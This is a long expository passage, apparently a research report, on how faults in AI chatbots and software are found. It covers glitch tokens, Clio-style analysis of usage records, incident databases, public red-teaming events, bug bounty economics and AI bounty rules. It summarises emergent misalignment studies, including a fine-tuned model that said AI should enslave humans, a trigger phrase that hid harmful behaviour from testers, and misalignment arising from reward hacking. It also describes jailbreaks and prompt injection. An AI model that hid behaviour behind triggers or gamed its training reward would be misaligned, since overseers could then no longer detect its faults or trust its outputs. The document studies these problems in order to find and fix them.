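Once researchers had named these "glitch tokens", they could test for them systematically, since every model has a finite vocabulary. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested every token in two open models by asking the model to repeat it, spell it and count its characters. In Llama 3.1 8B, 17% of tokens failed at least one test, as did 12% in Qwen3.8-27B. Spelling and counting are harder than repeating, so these figures don't mean that the problem has grown since 2023. The paper also cites reports of glitch tokens in GPT-5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.

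Most of these tokens will never cause anyone a problem, but some occur in ordinary work. When a user asked about "fortawesome", the maker of a well-known set of web icons, one model described a game about building forts. It answered correctly when the user put a space between "fort" and "awesome".

Repairs can also cause new faults. Tang and colleagues first tried removing the rules that join letters into glitch tokens. This fixed 37% of the glitch tokens in Llama and 41% in Qwen, but it broke so many normal tokens that both models ended up with more glitch tokens than before. For example, removing the rule for "rastructure" broke "Infrastructure". Their later method, which replaces each glitch token separately, fixed 85% of them on average across ten models without breaking any normal tokens in their tests.

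The second accidental discovery was more worrying. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security holes. The model then began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on a set of selected questions, while the original model never did. The team had been studying whether models can describe habits learned in training, and had not expected this habit to spread beyond code. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

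In another version of the experiment, the model wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. It also gave harmful answers to other questions, mostly when the phrase was present, so it would have seemed normal to a tester who didn't know the phrase.

Later work has partly explained the effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers found that a pattern of internal activity resembling a "toxic persona" grew stronger in the affected models, and that a few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to restore the model. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) reported that a similar effect can occur when a model learns to cheat on coding tasks during training. CrowdStrike suggests that the effect may also explain DeepSeek-R1's insecure code. If training had taught the model to treat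 certain groups as bad, mentioning one might have made it behave badly in general. This is a guess, because CrowdStrike had no access to DeepSeek's training records.

### Why found cases say little about the rest

This list can include only behaviours that somebody has found, so the cases show how discovery can happen but not how often it does or which route finds the most faults. Two famous accidents don't mean that accidents uncover more faults than complaints do, because when a developer quietly fixes a fault after a complaint, the case doesn't become famous.

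These cases were also probably easier to find than the faults that remain. The GPT-4o update reached hundreds of millions of people, the election tests concerned a national vote, and even the glitch tokens were in a list that a program could check in full. The delays are misleading for a similar reason. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so a chatbot fault that takes ten years to find can't have been found yet.

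People who look for AI faults tend to look in the same popular places, so a large overlap between their findings would be weak evidence that few faults remain. Ecologists face a comparable problem when they estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and fish again. If most of the second catch is marked, the lake probably holds few other fish. But the estimate is too low if some fish are much harder to catch than others, because both catches then consist mostly of the easy ones.

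### Reading usage records without reading conversations

A more systematic approach is to study how people use a chatbot. Developers hold records of huge numbers of conversations, but these contain medical worries, business secrets and much else that staff should not browse. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's solution, in which AI models read the conversations and analysts see only summaries of groups of conversations.

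Clio first uses a model to extract a few facts from each conversation, such as its topic and language, while leaving out personal details. Software then groups conversations with similar descriptions. Another model gives each group a title and a short summary, again without private information, and arranges the groups into a hierarchy that analysts can explore. Clio withholds groups that contain too few conversations or too few users.

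The system can reveal patterns that nobody had listed in advance. Anthropic used it to find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, which would have been hard to recognise from any one conversation. Staff also used it to find harmless conversations that their safety filters had wrongly flagged, including some about Dungeons & Dragons.

Sampling can miss small groups of conversations. The *Clio* study analysed one million conversations, and a random sample of that size would almost certainly contain none of the five conversations a year about the chameleon's painkiller.

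Analysing every conversation would not help much. The grouping software would probably put the five conversations in a larger group, such as "veterinary drug doses", whose summary would not mention the species. If they got their own group, the analyst would not see it, because it would be below the minimum size. That minimum protects users' privacy. Only a few dozen vets treat the species, which makes the error hard to notice but also means that a summary of their questions might identify one of them.

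This trade-off can be more severe in later systems. In *Urania* (2025), Google researchers describe a similar method with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the output hardly changes if any one record is removed. A method with that guarantee can't reliably report something that only one or two people did.

A summary of topics would not reveal the error in any case. The vet asked a sensible question and got a confident answer, so the conversation looks like a success. Potts and Sudhof used an AI model to look for failures instead of topics. This is closer to what is needed, but a model that can't identify the right dose would miss the error. Usage records are most helpful for finding uses that testers had not thought of. A developer that found many questions about exotic pets could then ask a reptile vet to write test questions.

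### User reports and incident databases

User reports avoid some of these problems, because the person who reports an error may be one of the few who can recognise it. Some reports also reach researchers. For example, the evidence that Tang and colleagues cite for glitch tokens in GPT-6 comes from OpenAI's developer community. But developers are unusually likely to know what a strange output means and where to report it, and some can earn a bounty for doing so.

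Most feedback contains much less information. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, as OpenAI notes, but doesn't show what. A small group of users may also not show up in the total number of ratings at all. If one in a hundred users who notice an error reports it, the four vets who spot the wrong dose each year would send one report every 25 years on average. The fifth vet, who doesn't spot it, would never report it.

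Incident databases collect failures that have caused harm, or might, for developers and researchers to use. They depend heavily on the press. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incident monitor that draws on news stories. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) recorded CrowdStrike's finding in September, two months before CrowdStrike published its full account. The OECD classed it as an incident that had caused indirect harm, although the evidence came from an experiment.

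That entry shows how quickly a fault can enter a database once journalists take an interest. Faults that the English-language press ignores are less likely to be recorded. Gaikwad, relying on Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos's 2025 study of news coverage, thinks the databases record too few harms to marginalised or remote groups. He adds that fixing recorded incidents faster would not help, because developers would only get better at repairing the kinds of harm they already hear about.

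Gaikwad thinks learning from incidents has worked for some faults. In 2023 another team got GPT-4 to comply with harmful requests 79% of the time by translating them into languages with little online text. His own rate about two years later was 9%, which fits the idea that developers had learned from such reports. But the two tests used different models and requests, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from that learning.

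A count of incidents is therefore a poor guide to where AI systems fail. It would not include the chameleon's death, for example. If there are no entries for a language, chatbots might be very reliable in that language, or there might be no journalist covering AI in it.

### Public red-teaming events

Organisers of public red-teaming events invite many people to attack AI systems, hoping that a varied crowd will find what a developer's staff would miss. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three such events, all held in late 2024 with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence.

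The first was part of a pilot programme at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. They attacked three language models in three settings that the programme had chosen. They tried to get a meal planner to give harmful advice about food, a travel adviser to make factual errors or propose absurd trips, and a film and television guide to reveal spoilers.

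The organisers then selected people from the 30 highest scorers for a second event, held at a security conference in October 2024. Two teams attacked office software and other products that four companies or teams had submitted. They looked for failures in six categories from an existing list of AI risks and judged how useful the list was. Knight reported in *WIRED* in 2025 that they found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave over two days. NIST never published its report on the exercise, so other companies with similar products could not learn from the findings, though the developers may have.

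Participants in the third event, held with a Singapore government agency, worked in person and online to look for cultural bias in nine countries and languages in the Asia-Pacific region. Kennedy and colleagues report that the results supplied data for new benchmarks and showed where more work was needed. This design may be the most promising of the three for finding obscure behaviour, because the organisers recruited people for their knowledge of a place rather than their skill at making a chatbot fail.

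The first two events tested whether a crowd could find more examples of failures that the organisers had already named. Participants in the first had no reason to ask the meal planner about reptiles, and a vet who did might have found a real error without scoring a point. Choosing the highest scorers for the second round favoured people who were good at producing the listed failures. Someone with rare knowledge but little talent for attacking software would probably not have qualified.

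For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public events. They found that these events let the public examine only systems that companies had already built, and gave them no say in systems still under development. They also think the events teach people how AI systems fail. That may be of some help in discovering failures, because a vet who has seen a chatbot fill a gap in one fact with a detail from another might recognise the same error when it gives a wrong dose.

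A public event could make more use of such knowledge by setting aside time for open questions. Organisers could ask participants to test the AI on the subject they know best and explain any errors they find, and offer a prize for the most surprising error. Somebody would still have to check the answers, which is harder than checking whether a film guide has given away an ending.

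## Where do security researchers look, and what do rewards change?

Security researchers who hunt for flaws in ordinary software mostly choose where to look, whereas the organisers of a public red-teaming event direct participants. Bounty programmes have kept years of records of what these researchers found and earned. No other freely chosen searching is as well measured, so it is a useful guide to which faults people neglect.

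Many programmers are reassured by the saying "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," from Eric Raymond, an advocate of open-source software, whose code anyone can read. He meant that if enough people examine a program, every fault will be easy for somebody to spot. That helps with obscure faults only if enough people examine the obscure parts of the program, which nobody is required to do.

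### The rush to new bounty programmes

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) tested the saying in its title with records from HackerOne, a platform that hosts bug bounties for companies. The records covered the rewards that 35 public programmes had paid up to February 2016.

Researchers found about 2.1 times as many bugs in programmes that attracted twice as many people. But each researcher found a limited number in any one programme. On curves fitted to the data, finding a tenth bug in the same programme was about 70 times rarer than finding a first.

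The team explains this with a theory from Brady and colleagues. Each person has particular skills and habits, finds the bugs in a piece of software that these reveal, and then struggles to find more. A newcomer with different skills can find bugs that earlier searchers missed.

The link between researchers and bugs is less impressive than it looks, though, because a programme with many bugs to find may attract more people. The data also cover only people who earned a reward, so every researcher counted had found at least one bug.

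Rewards for later bugs were higher on average, but not by enough to keep researchers in one programme. The team multiplied the chance of reaching a given number of bugs by the total reward for finding them. By this measure, aiming for ten bugs rather than one was worth about a third as much in a single programme, but about one and a half times as much across all the programmes. The calculation leaves out the researcher's time, which the team could not measure, but it suggests that moving to another programme was the sensible choice.

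Most programmes had a burst of discoveries within weeks of opening. The discovery rate then fell roughly in proportion to time raised to the power of −0.4, so the tenth week's rate was about 40% of the first week's. However, Twitter's programme received reports at an almost constant rate, and reports to the programme of VKontakte, a Russian social network, peaked months after the programme opened.

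New programmes also drew reports away from existing ones. In the team's simpler models, each programme that opened in a given month was associated with 1.2 to 1.4 fewer reports to each existing programme. The oldest programmes lost less than younger ones, although the team had expected them to lose the most. This may be because the models measure losses as a number of reports rather than as a percentage, and a programme that already receives few reports has few to lose.

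Reports may fall because researchers have left or because few bugs remain, and a company that sees only the drop can't tell which. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (Rescorla, 2005) cites an argument by Brady and colleagues that testing a large system soon brings diminishing returns once the most obvious bugs are gone.

### How hunters choose a target

In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) asked 56 bug hunters to list everything that influences their work, asked 159 to rate the resulting factors, and interviewed 24. Fifteen of the factors concerned how hunters choose a programme.

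Scope came first, with a score of 0.156, followed by the expected reward (0.120), the table of rewards for each kind of bug (0.117) and familiarity with the technology (0.113). The scores are designed so that the chance of a hunter ranking one factor above another equals the first factor's score divided by the sum of the two. A hunter would therefore rank scope above expected reward about 57% of the time, and above the company's line of business, which scored 0.021, about 88% of the time.

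Most interviewees preferred a wide scope because it gave them more places to find a bug. Most also preferred technology they already knew, which makes them less likely to examine an unusual system. The low score for line of business suggests that hunters don't avoid small or unglamorous industries but have little reason to seek them out.

The age of a programme also scored low (0.023), which seems to conflict with the rush that Maillart and colleagues found. In the interviews, 12 hunters preferred newer programmes, mostly because they expected more bugs to remain. Six preferred older programmes, some because the staff there had more experience handling reports. Hunters may also leave a programme when they stop finding bugs in it, without considering its age.

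Publicity also influences where researchers look. Eighteen interviewees said they learned from the bug reports that companies publish, and four said that people reuse the methods in those reports on other companies' systems. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes how researchers rush to examine a piece of code as soon as someone discloses a flaw in it. One person compared this to children's football, in which everyone follows whoever runs towards the ball.

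The survey relies on what bug hunters said about themselves. Most who took part in the rating were under 30 and had publicly reported a bug. The survey can't show what would attract people who have never tried bug hunting, such as vets.

### What Google got for tripling its top reward

In July 2024 Google raised the maximum reward in its main bounty programme from $31,337 to $101,010, the first substantial change to its rewards since 2013. The increase offers a rare chance to see what happens when rewards rise.

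*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) analysed the results from inside Google, using data on 957 distinct bugs from 487 researchers between January 2023 and December 2024. It left out bugs from special grants and live events, because Google had aimed both at its best researchers.

Google's staff label each bug with a tier and a severity. The tier describes the target, with Tier 0 reserved for the most sensitive systems, where a flaw could have global impact. Severity describes how damaging the attack would be. Staff also label reports of exceptional quality "high merit".

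The team compared these groups by calculating an elasticity for each, which is the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in the reward. For example, reports of high- or critical-severity bugs rose by 55% while the average payment for them rose by 230%, giving an elasticity of 0.24. A value above 1 means that reports grew by a larger percentage than the reward. The table below shows the results. The Tier 0 counts are approximate because they are calculated from percentages that Wang and colleagues published.

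| Bugs | Per month before | Per month after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 35.4 | 48.3 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| High merit | 1.5 | 4.7 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| Tier 0 | about 0.3 | about 3.3 | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

Reports of Tier 0 bugs rose by three a month, from roughly one every three months. Because there were so few at the start, a small number of extra reports makes a very large percentage difference, which is why the interval is so wide. The elasticity of 7.24 is therefore a poor guide to what another reward increase would do. But even the bottom of the interval, 2.20, is well above the top of the interval for high-severity bugs, so Tier 0 reports almost certainly responded more.

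The low elasticities for the broader groups may understate how strongly researchers respond to rewards. Wang and colleagues used the average reward that Google paid, which rises when researchers switch to kinds of bug that pay more, even if the reward for each kind stays the same. A larger rise in the average makes the elasticity smaller.

The team is cautious about whether the money caused the increase. Reports did not rise significantly in two other Google programmes that kept their old reward tables. A test for a sudden jump in July 2024 found about 2.3 more Tier 0 bugs a month, but no clear jump in high-severity bugs or in the total. Wang and colleagues call the Tier 0 result the closest they have to causal evidence. They knew of no major reward changes at competing companies during the period, but could not check every programme, or the brokers who buy flaws and resell them to governments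 and others.

Google also opened a separate programme for its cloud products in October 2024, and the publicity may have brought in some reports. When the team excluded cloud bugs, it still found an increase in Tier 0 and high-merit reports, but not in the total number of reports.

Meanwhile, Tier 2, which covers ordinary Google products, fell from about 29% of reports to 14%. The number of Tier 2 bugs fell less sharply, by about a third, because the total grew. Wang and colleagues think researchers may have moved their effort from these bugs to more valuable ones. Many Tier 2 rewards had also gone up. The maximum for taking control of a server through an ordinary product rose from $31,337 to $75,000. If researchers did move, raising Tier 2 rewards was not enough to keep them there when other bugs paid more. But Google redrew its reward table at the same time, so part of the shift may reflect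 how its staff sorted bugs into tiers.

Tier 3, the lowest, complicates this explanation. The study reports no change in its rewards, so researchers who cared only about money should have abandoned it first, yet its share of reports did not fall. Wang and colleagues suggest that bounty programmes have two kinds of participant. Professionals, for whom bug hunting is a major source of income, respond to changes in rewards. The majority report bugs they come across while using a product, and need only enough money to make the paperwork worthwhile. If this second group supplies many of the Tier 3 bugs, higher rewards in other tiers would make little difference to them.

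The number of newcomers each month stayed about the same, which fits this account. Returning researchers and a few unusually productive newcomers did much of the extra work on the most valuable bugs. None of the newcomers who found the most bugs overall had moved from another Google programme. Some may have come from other companies' programmes, in which case those companies lost part of what Google gained.

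The study is good evidence that money can draw skilled people to a chosen target within months. The evidence that they neglect other targets as a result is weaker, but they have to take the time from something else, and faults that earn no reward are left to people who find them by accident.

### How often two people find the same flaw

If researchers choose similar targets, they should sometimes find the same flaw. How often they do is a rough measure of how thoroughly others are searching. It also matters to governments, because an intelligence agency that keeps a flaw secret for its own use is betting that no criminal or rival will find it.

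Ablon and Bogart studied more than 200 secret flaws that a private research group had found and turned into working attacks between 2002 and 2016. Outsiders discovered and published about 5.7% of the flaws in the group's stock in a typical year, and about 40% over the whole 14 years. The average flaw remained secret for 6.9 years.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined 2,679 serious flaws that people had reported to the makers of four pieces of software. More than one finder had reported 12.7% of them. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14.0% for Firefox, 21.9% for the Android phone system and 3.5% for OpenSSL, a code library that websites use for encryption.

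Much of the gap between the studies comes from what the researchers counted. Ablon and Bogart compared one group's secrets with what the public knew, so they would miss a second group that found the same flaw and kept quiet. A skilled team had also selected those flaws for attacks, and such flaws may be harder to find. Herr and colleagues counted any two parties who reported the same flaw, including the makers and their automated tests.

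The gap may also be smaller than it looks. Ablon and Bogart assumed a constant risk of discovery when they estimated 6.9 years, which works out at about 13% a year. Their 5.7% is a median across yearly periods, so it gives no extra weight to years with many discoveries. It also comes from a somewhat different set of flaws.

Each study probably misses some rediscoveries. People seldom report a flaw once a fix is public, so Herr and colleagues could count only duplicates reported before then. Some duplicates were not fully independent, because researchers follow one another's work. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the duplicates arrived within a month of the first report. Less serious flaws may have more duplicates. In figures that the bounty company Bugcrowd gave Herr and colleagues, the duplicate rate was 16.9% for the most serious class of flaw and 28.1% for the next.

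Even in these heavily searched programs, most serious flaws had only one recorded finder before they were fixed. If those finders had been searching other programs, many of the flaws would probably have lasted longer. Flaws should last much longer in code that few people examine. Suppose 100 people, searching independently and equally well, take one year on average to find a particular flaw. One of them searching alone would take 100 years on average to find a flaw of the same difficulty.

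No good measurement exists for such code. OpenSSL's low rate is weak evidence because it rests on two duplicates among 57 flaws, and its volunteers did not always record a second finder. Ablon and Bogart point out that a low rate could mean either that flaws are plentiful or that they are very hard to find. It may also mean that researchers searched different parts of the code.

### Old flaws in well-known software

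OpenSSL also contained Heartbleed, the most famous example of a flaw that many people should have been able to find. The flaw, which became public in April 2014, let attackers read passwords and other secrets from a server's memory. As much as two thirds of web traffic then relied on OpenSSL, according to Herr and colleagues, but the project had very little money. The flaw was in the code for a little over two years before a Google researcher and a Finnish security company found it independently, within days of each other. OpenSSL's records credit only the Google researcher.

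Raymond's saying is about people who examine a program, and Heartbleed shows that a popular program may have very few of them. Almost no one who used OpenSSL knew they were using it.

Flaws can also survive in software that experts do examine. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes two that its model Claude Mythos Preview found. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for exceptional security. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The other was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. The maintainers have since fixed both flaws.

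The FFmpeg flaw shows why a well-tested line of code may still be unsafe. Running a line shows only that it worked with the values it was given. For example, a line that divides one number by another works until the second number is zero. A coverage measure that records which lines the tests have run would count that line as examined after the first run, and the next five million runs would not change the score.

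A flaw may be more likely to survive if researchers believe that flaws of its kind have already been checked for. A former manager of attack developers told Ablon and Bogart that the flaws most likely to last were of kinds that other researchers had already examined thoroughly, such as faults in the handling of fonts. Other researchers they spoke to agreed. This is professional opinion, and Ablon and Bogart found no characteristic that reliably predicted how long a flaw would last when they analysed 127 of them. If the opinion is right, it would explain why a careful project can contain a flaw that is decades old.

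Anthropic says such flaws last so long because few people have the skill to find them, and reports that AI has sharply reduced the cost of looking. Cheaper searching should make fashion and bounty tables matter less in deciding where to look, because a maintainer can have a model read every file, including those no bug hunter would choose. Somebody still has to decide to run the search and pay for it, which is harder for a neglected project than for a famous one.

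### How far the comparison with AI goes

People who test AI systems for pay, reputation or interest face many of the same choices as bug hunters. A new model is more tempting than an old one, a familiar kind of failure is easier to find than an unfamiliar one, and a published failure shows others where to look. The cluster of tests on election questions in 2026 looks like security researchers converging on one piece of code. Nobody has measured these habits among AI testers as carefully as Maillart or Wang and their colleagues did for software, so it is a reasonable guess that the two groups behave alike.

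An attacker who found the OpenBSD flaw could have used it against every machine running the system, however unlikely the owner was to trigger it by accident. The chameleon error mostly harms people who happen to ask about that drug and that species, so leaving it unexamined is easier to defend than leaving an obscure security flaw unexamined. However, an AI fault that an attacker can trigger on purpose is closer to the OpenBSD case.

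Security flaws are also easier to prove than errors like a wrong dose, which most people cannot tell from a right one. A researcher who can crash a server can show anyone how to do it again, and viewers need no special knowledge to see that the server is down.

Programmers can also trace most software flaws to particular lines of code, which is how Herr and colleagues could tell that two people had reported the same one. A language model's answers come from billions of numbers adjusted together in training, and no line of code contains the chameleon's dose. If one vet reports a wrong dose for a chameleon and another reports one for a gecko, there may be no simple way to tell whether they have found the same fault. Glitch tokens are a partial exception, because each has a place in the model's vocabulary.

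Once programmers have located a flaw, they can usually write a patch, a small change to the code that removes it. They can then run the attack again to confirm that it fails. Many users are slow to install patches, and software that its maker no longer supports may never get one. Ablon and Bogart call the flaws in such software "immortal". A patch normally leaves the rest of the program unchanged, but retraining a chatbot to give the right dose for the chameleon may also change its answers about other animals. The developer can find out only by asking about them.

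## Who pays for reports of AI faults, and who has time to read them?

A developer that corrected the chameleon dose would have to pay for the repair and for checking the answers about other animals, but the error costs the developer almost nothing. The animal's owner bears the loss and doesn't know that a chatbot was involved. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the person or company whose decision causes it. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o, by contrast, embarrassed OpenAI within three days, so the company had its own reasons to want a warning.

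A bug bounty pays people for such warnings. A company that considers only its own interests will pay no more for a report than the report saves the company, which may be far less than it saves everyone else. Suppose the overdose kills one chameleon a year, whose owner would have paid $2,000 to save it, and a reptile vet could find and document the error for $500. The work is worth doing, but the developer would lose $500 by paying for it.

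### What economists say about disclosure

Economists studied this problem in ordinary software during the 2000s. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a software maker that knows about a security flaw and must decide how soon to release a patch. Hurrying costs the maker more, but each day of delay exposes its users to attack. Because the maker bears only part of the users' losses, it tends to release the patch later than would be best overall. If it bears a tenth of them, for example, it will keep delaying as long as another day saves it more than a tenth of what that day costs the users.

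In the model, a public body can shorten the delay by announcing that it will publish the flaw after a fixed period, which makes waiting more expensive for the maker. Security researchers use a similar threat by conventionally publishing a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch if one appears sooner, according to Anthropic's account of its own policy.

The threat of publication seems to work. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) found that once a flaw was public, the software's maker was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Some of the pressure may come from investors. Telang and Wattal (2007) found that a software company's share price fell by about 0.6% on average when someone announced a flaw in its products, and by more if no patch was ready.

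Investors wouldn't sell shares in an AI company over an error about one species of chameleon, though, so disclosure puts the least pressure on companies over the faults they already had the least reason to fix. But disclosure is safer for errors like this than for security flaws, which attackers can exploit once they are published. Publishing a wrong dose mainly helps vets, who can then ignore it.

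The model also assumes that the maker could work faster if it chose to. That is a fair assumption about a large company, but not about a volunteer who maintains free software in the evenings.

### What AI bounties accept

AI companies now run several kinds of bounty. Some of their rules concern jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Others concern prompt injection, in which an attacker takes control of an AI agent by hiding instructions in something it will read, such as a web page. The table below compares three OpenAI programmes with Google's programme for its AI products.

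| Programme | What it pays for | Top reward | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty, as raised in November 2026 | Security flaws in products such as ChatGPT | $30,000 for most critical flaws; $100,000 for exceptional ones, or $172,000 with bonuses | The fault must be a security flaw |
| OpenAI biology bounty, July 2026 | A "universal" jailbreak that defeats a fixed biosafety challenge | $50,000 | Researchers must apply and sign a confidentiality agreement |
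| OpenAI safety bounty, March 2026 | Hijacked or misbehaving agents, leaks of company secrets, evasion of account controls | $7,500 | No jailbreaks; other faults case by case |
| Google AI bounty | Attacks that alter accounts, leak data or extract a model's parameters | $20,000 | No jailbreaks, prompt injections or alignment issues |

The highest rewards go to faults that would hurt the company most. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI more than quadrupled, on average, the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws. It also added larger bonuses for loyal researchers and separate funds for testing newly launched features. If researchers respond as they did when Google raised its rewards, OpenAI will get more work from experienced people, and the new funds will direct some of that work to the new features.

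The biology bounty pays for failures in a model's answers, but only those OpenAI chose beforehand. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got the model to answer all ten of the programme's questions on biological and chemical safety. OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward and turned it into a continuing private programme. Because the challenge is fixed, both sides can tell when someone has won, and OpenAI doesn't have to judge whether an unexpected answer is harmful.

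The safety bounty comes closest to what the vet needs, because OpenAI (2026) created it for harms that are not security flaws. A prompt injection must work at least half the time to qualify. OpenAI will consider faults outside its listed categories if they involve "direct paths to user harm and actionable, discrete remediation steps". SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that the $7,500 maximum is for reports that describe severe, consistently reproducible problems and clearly recommend how to deal with them.

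The chameleon dose might narrowly qualify for the reward. It is easy to reproduce, it can lead directly to a death (if OpenAI counts an animal's death as harm to the user), and the company could correct that one number. But the wider habit of borrowing doses from other species has no single fix. A vet who wanted the reward would therefore do better to report the number than the habit, although the habit endangers more animals.

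### Faults that show up only in the statistics

Statistical faults are even harder to check. CrowdStrike, for example, reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code more often when the customer was in Tibet. Someone checking that report with a single request would probably get secure code. Even an insecure program would prove little, because the model often writes those for other customers too. The evidence is the difference between two rates, and measuring it takes hundreds of programs.

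OpenAI applies its 50% rule only to prompt injection, but it shows why companies prefer faults they can easily reproduce. If a fault occurs half the time, someone who repeats the test five times has a 97% chance of seeing it at least once. A small difference between groups might take days to check and could turn out to be chance.

Google excludes jailbreaks and alignment issues from its AI bug bounty because it does not think a bounty is "the right format for addressing content-related issues", according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google asks people to report them through the product instead, with details of the model and the context. OpenAI gave a similar reason when it opened its first bounty. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes the company as calling model safety issues "not individual,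 discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". OpenAI provided a separate form for reporting them.

It is reasonable for a company not to pay for reports of individual bad answers. A model can give bad answers to an almost unlimited number of questions, so paying for each one would attract people who produce them in bulk. It is also hard to say what any single report was worth, because one retraining run might fix a thousand bad answers or none. A company can also learn more from many unpaid reports of similar failures than from one expensive example.

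However, an in-product report is a poor substitute when someone has found a rare fault. The vet would earn nothing for the hour it takes to document the error properly, and a report about one species would look like an isolated complaint. CrowdStrike published its finding itself, which is a realistic option for a security company with a research team and a reputation to build. The vet could write to a professional journal, which would warn other vets but wouldn't oblige the developer to do anything.

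### A flood of reports

A company could try to solve this by inviting everyone to report whatever they find. Open-source software shows what might happen. Its maintainers, who look after a project's code and decide which changes to accept, have usually welcomed security reports from anyone, and AI has made such reports very easy to produce.

Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* cites Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation, who estimated that a popular project used to receive two or three reports a week and a less popular one about one a month. By early 2026, some projects were getting hundreds at a time. Robinson said a maintainer might spend two to eight hours on each report, so 100 reports would take one person five to twenty working weeks. Many of the people who sent reports could not answer questions about what their AI tools had found.

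Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, estimated that fewer than 5% of the reports it received in 2025 were legitimate. He closed the project's bounty in early 2026 and began accepting reports again a month later, but no longer paid for them. Ending payment removes the incentive to send worthless reports, but also some of the incentive to do careful work.

Other programmes changed their rules too:

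- The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that software companies had supported since 2012, paused new submissions in spring 2026. It had spent 80% of its payouts on finding flaws and 20% on fixing them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, and its operator, HackerOne, thought that balance had to change.
- Node.js, a system for running JavaScript programs, then lost its own bounty because the fund had paid for it, as Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains.
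- Google tightened its open-source programme in March. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) describes the change as a refusal of AI-generated reports, although the Google statement it quotes asks for "higher-quality proof". Google later stopped taking reports of product vulnerabilities in that programme for a time.
- GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, split its bounty into a public and a private scheme in July, according to Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*.

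A private scheme saves reviewers' time by admitting only people with a good record of reporting faults. It would probably exclude the vet, who has just one fault to report and has never reported one before.

AI-written reports then got better. Language models' success rate on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding software flaws, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Anthropic says maintainers who used to receive mostly "slop" now get high-quality reports. But a valid report takes more of a maintainer's time than a worthless one, because it also needs a patch. curl tightened its rules again on 26 October 2026 and now accepts low- and medium-severity reports only in public.

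### What Project Glasswing found, and what happened to it

The best figures on this problem come from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. About 50 partner organisations used Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software, while Anthropic searched more than 1,000 open-source projects. The partners' results are mostly private, but Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that tracks the open-source findings from discovery to repair.

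By 22 May the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. People, mostly at six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of these serious flaws and judged 90.6% of them valid and 62.4% high or critical. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, of which 75 had patches.

The next table covers flaws of every severity unless noted otherwise. The May figures for reports and patches come from Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list that quotes the dashboard as it was at the time.

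| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Assessed by people | 1,752 (serious ones only) | 6,376 |
| Valid, as a share of those assessed | 90.6% | 94.2% |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Human review is the bottleneck. The firms have assessed at most about 860 possible flaws a month since May, assuming they had assessed only those 1,752 flaws before then. At that rate, the 31,590 possible flaws still waiting in November would take three years to review. The list also grew by almost 9,000 between early October and early November, while reviewers got through only a few hundred.

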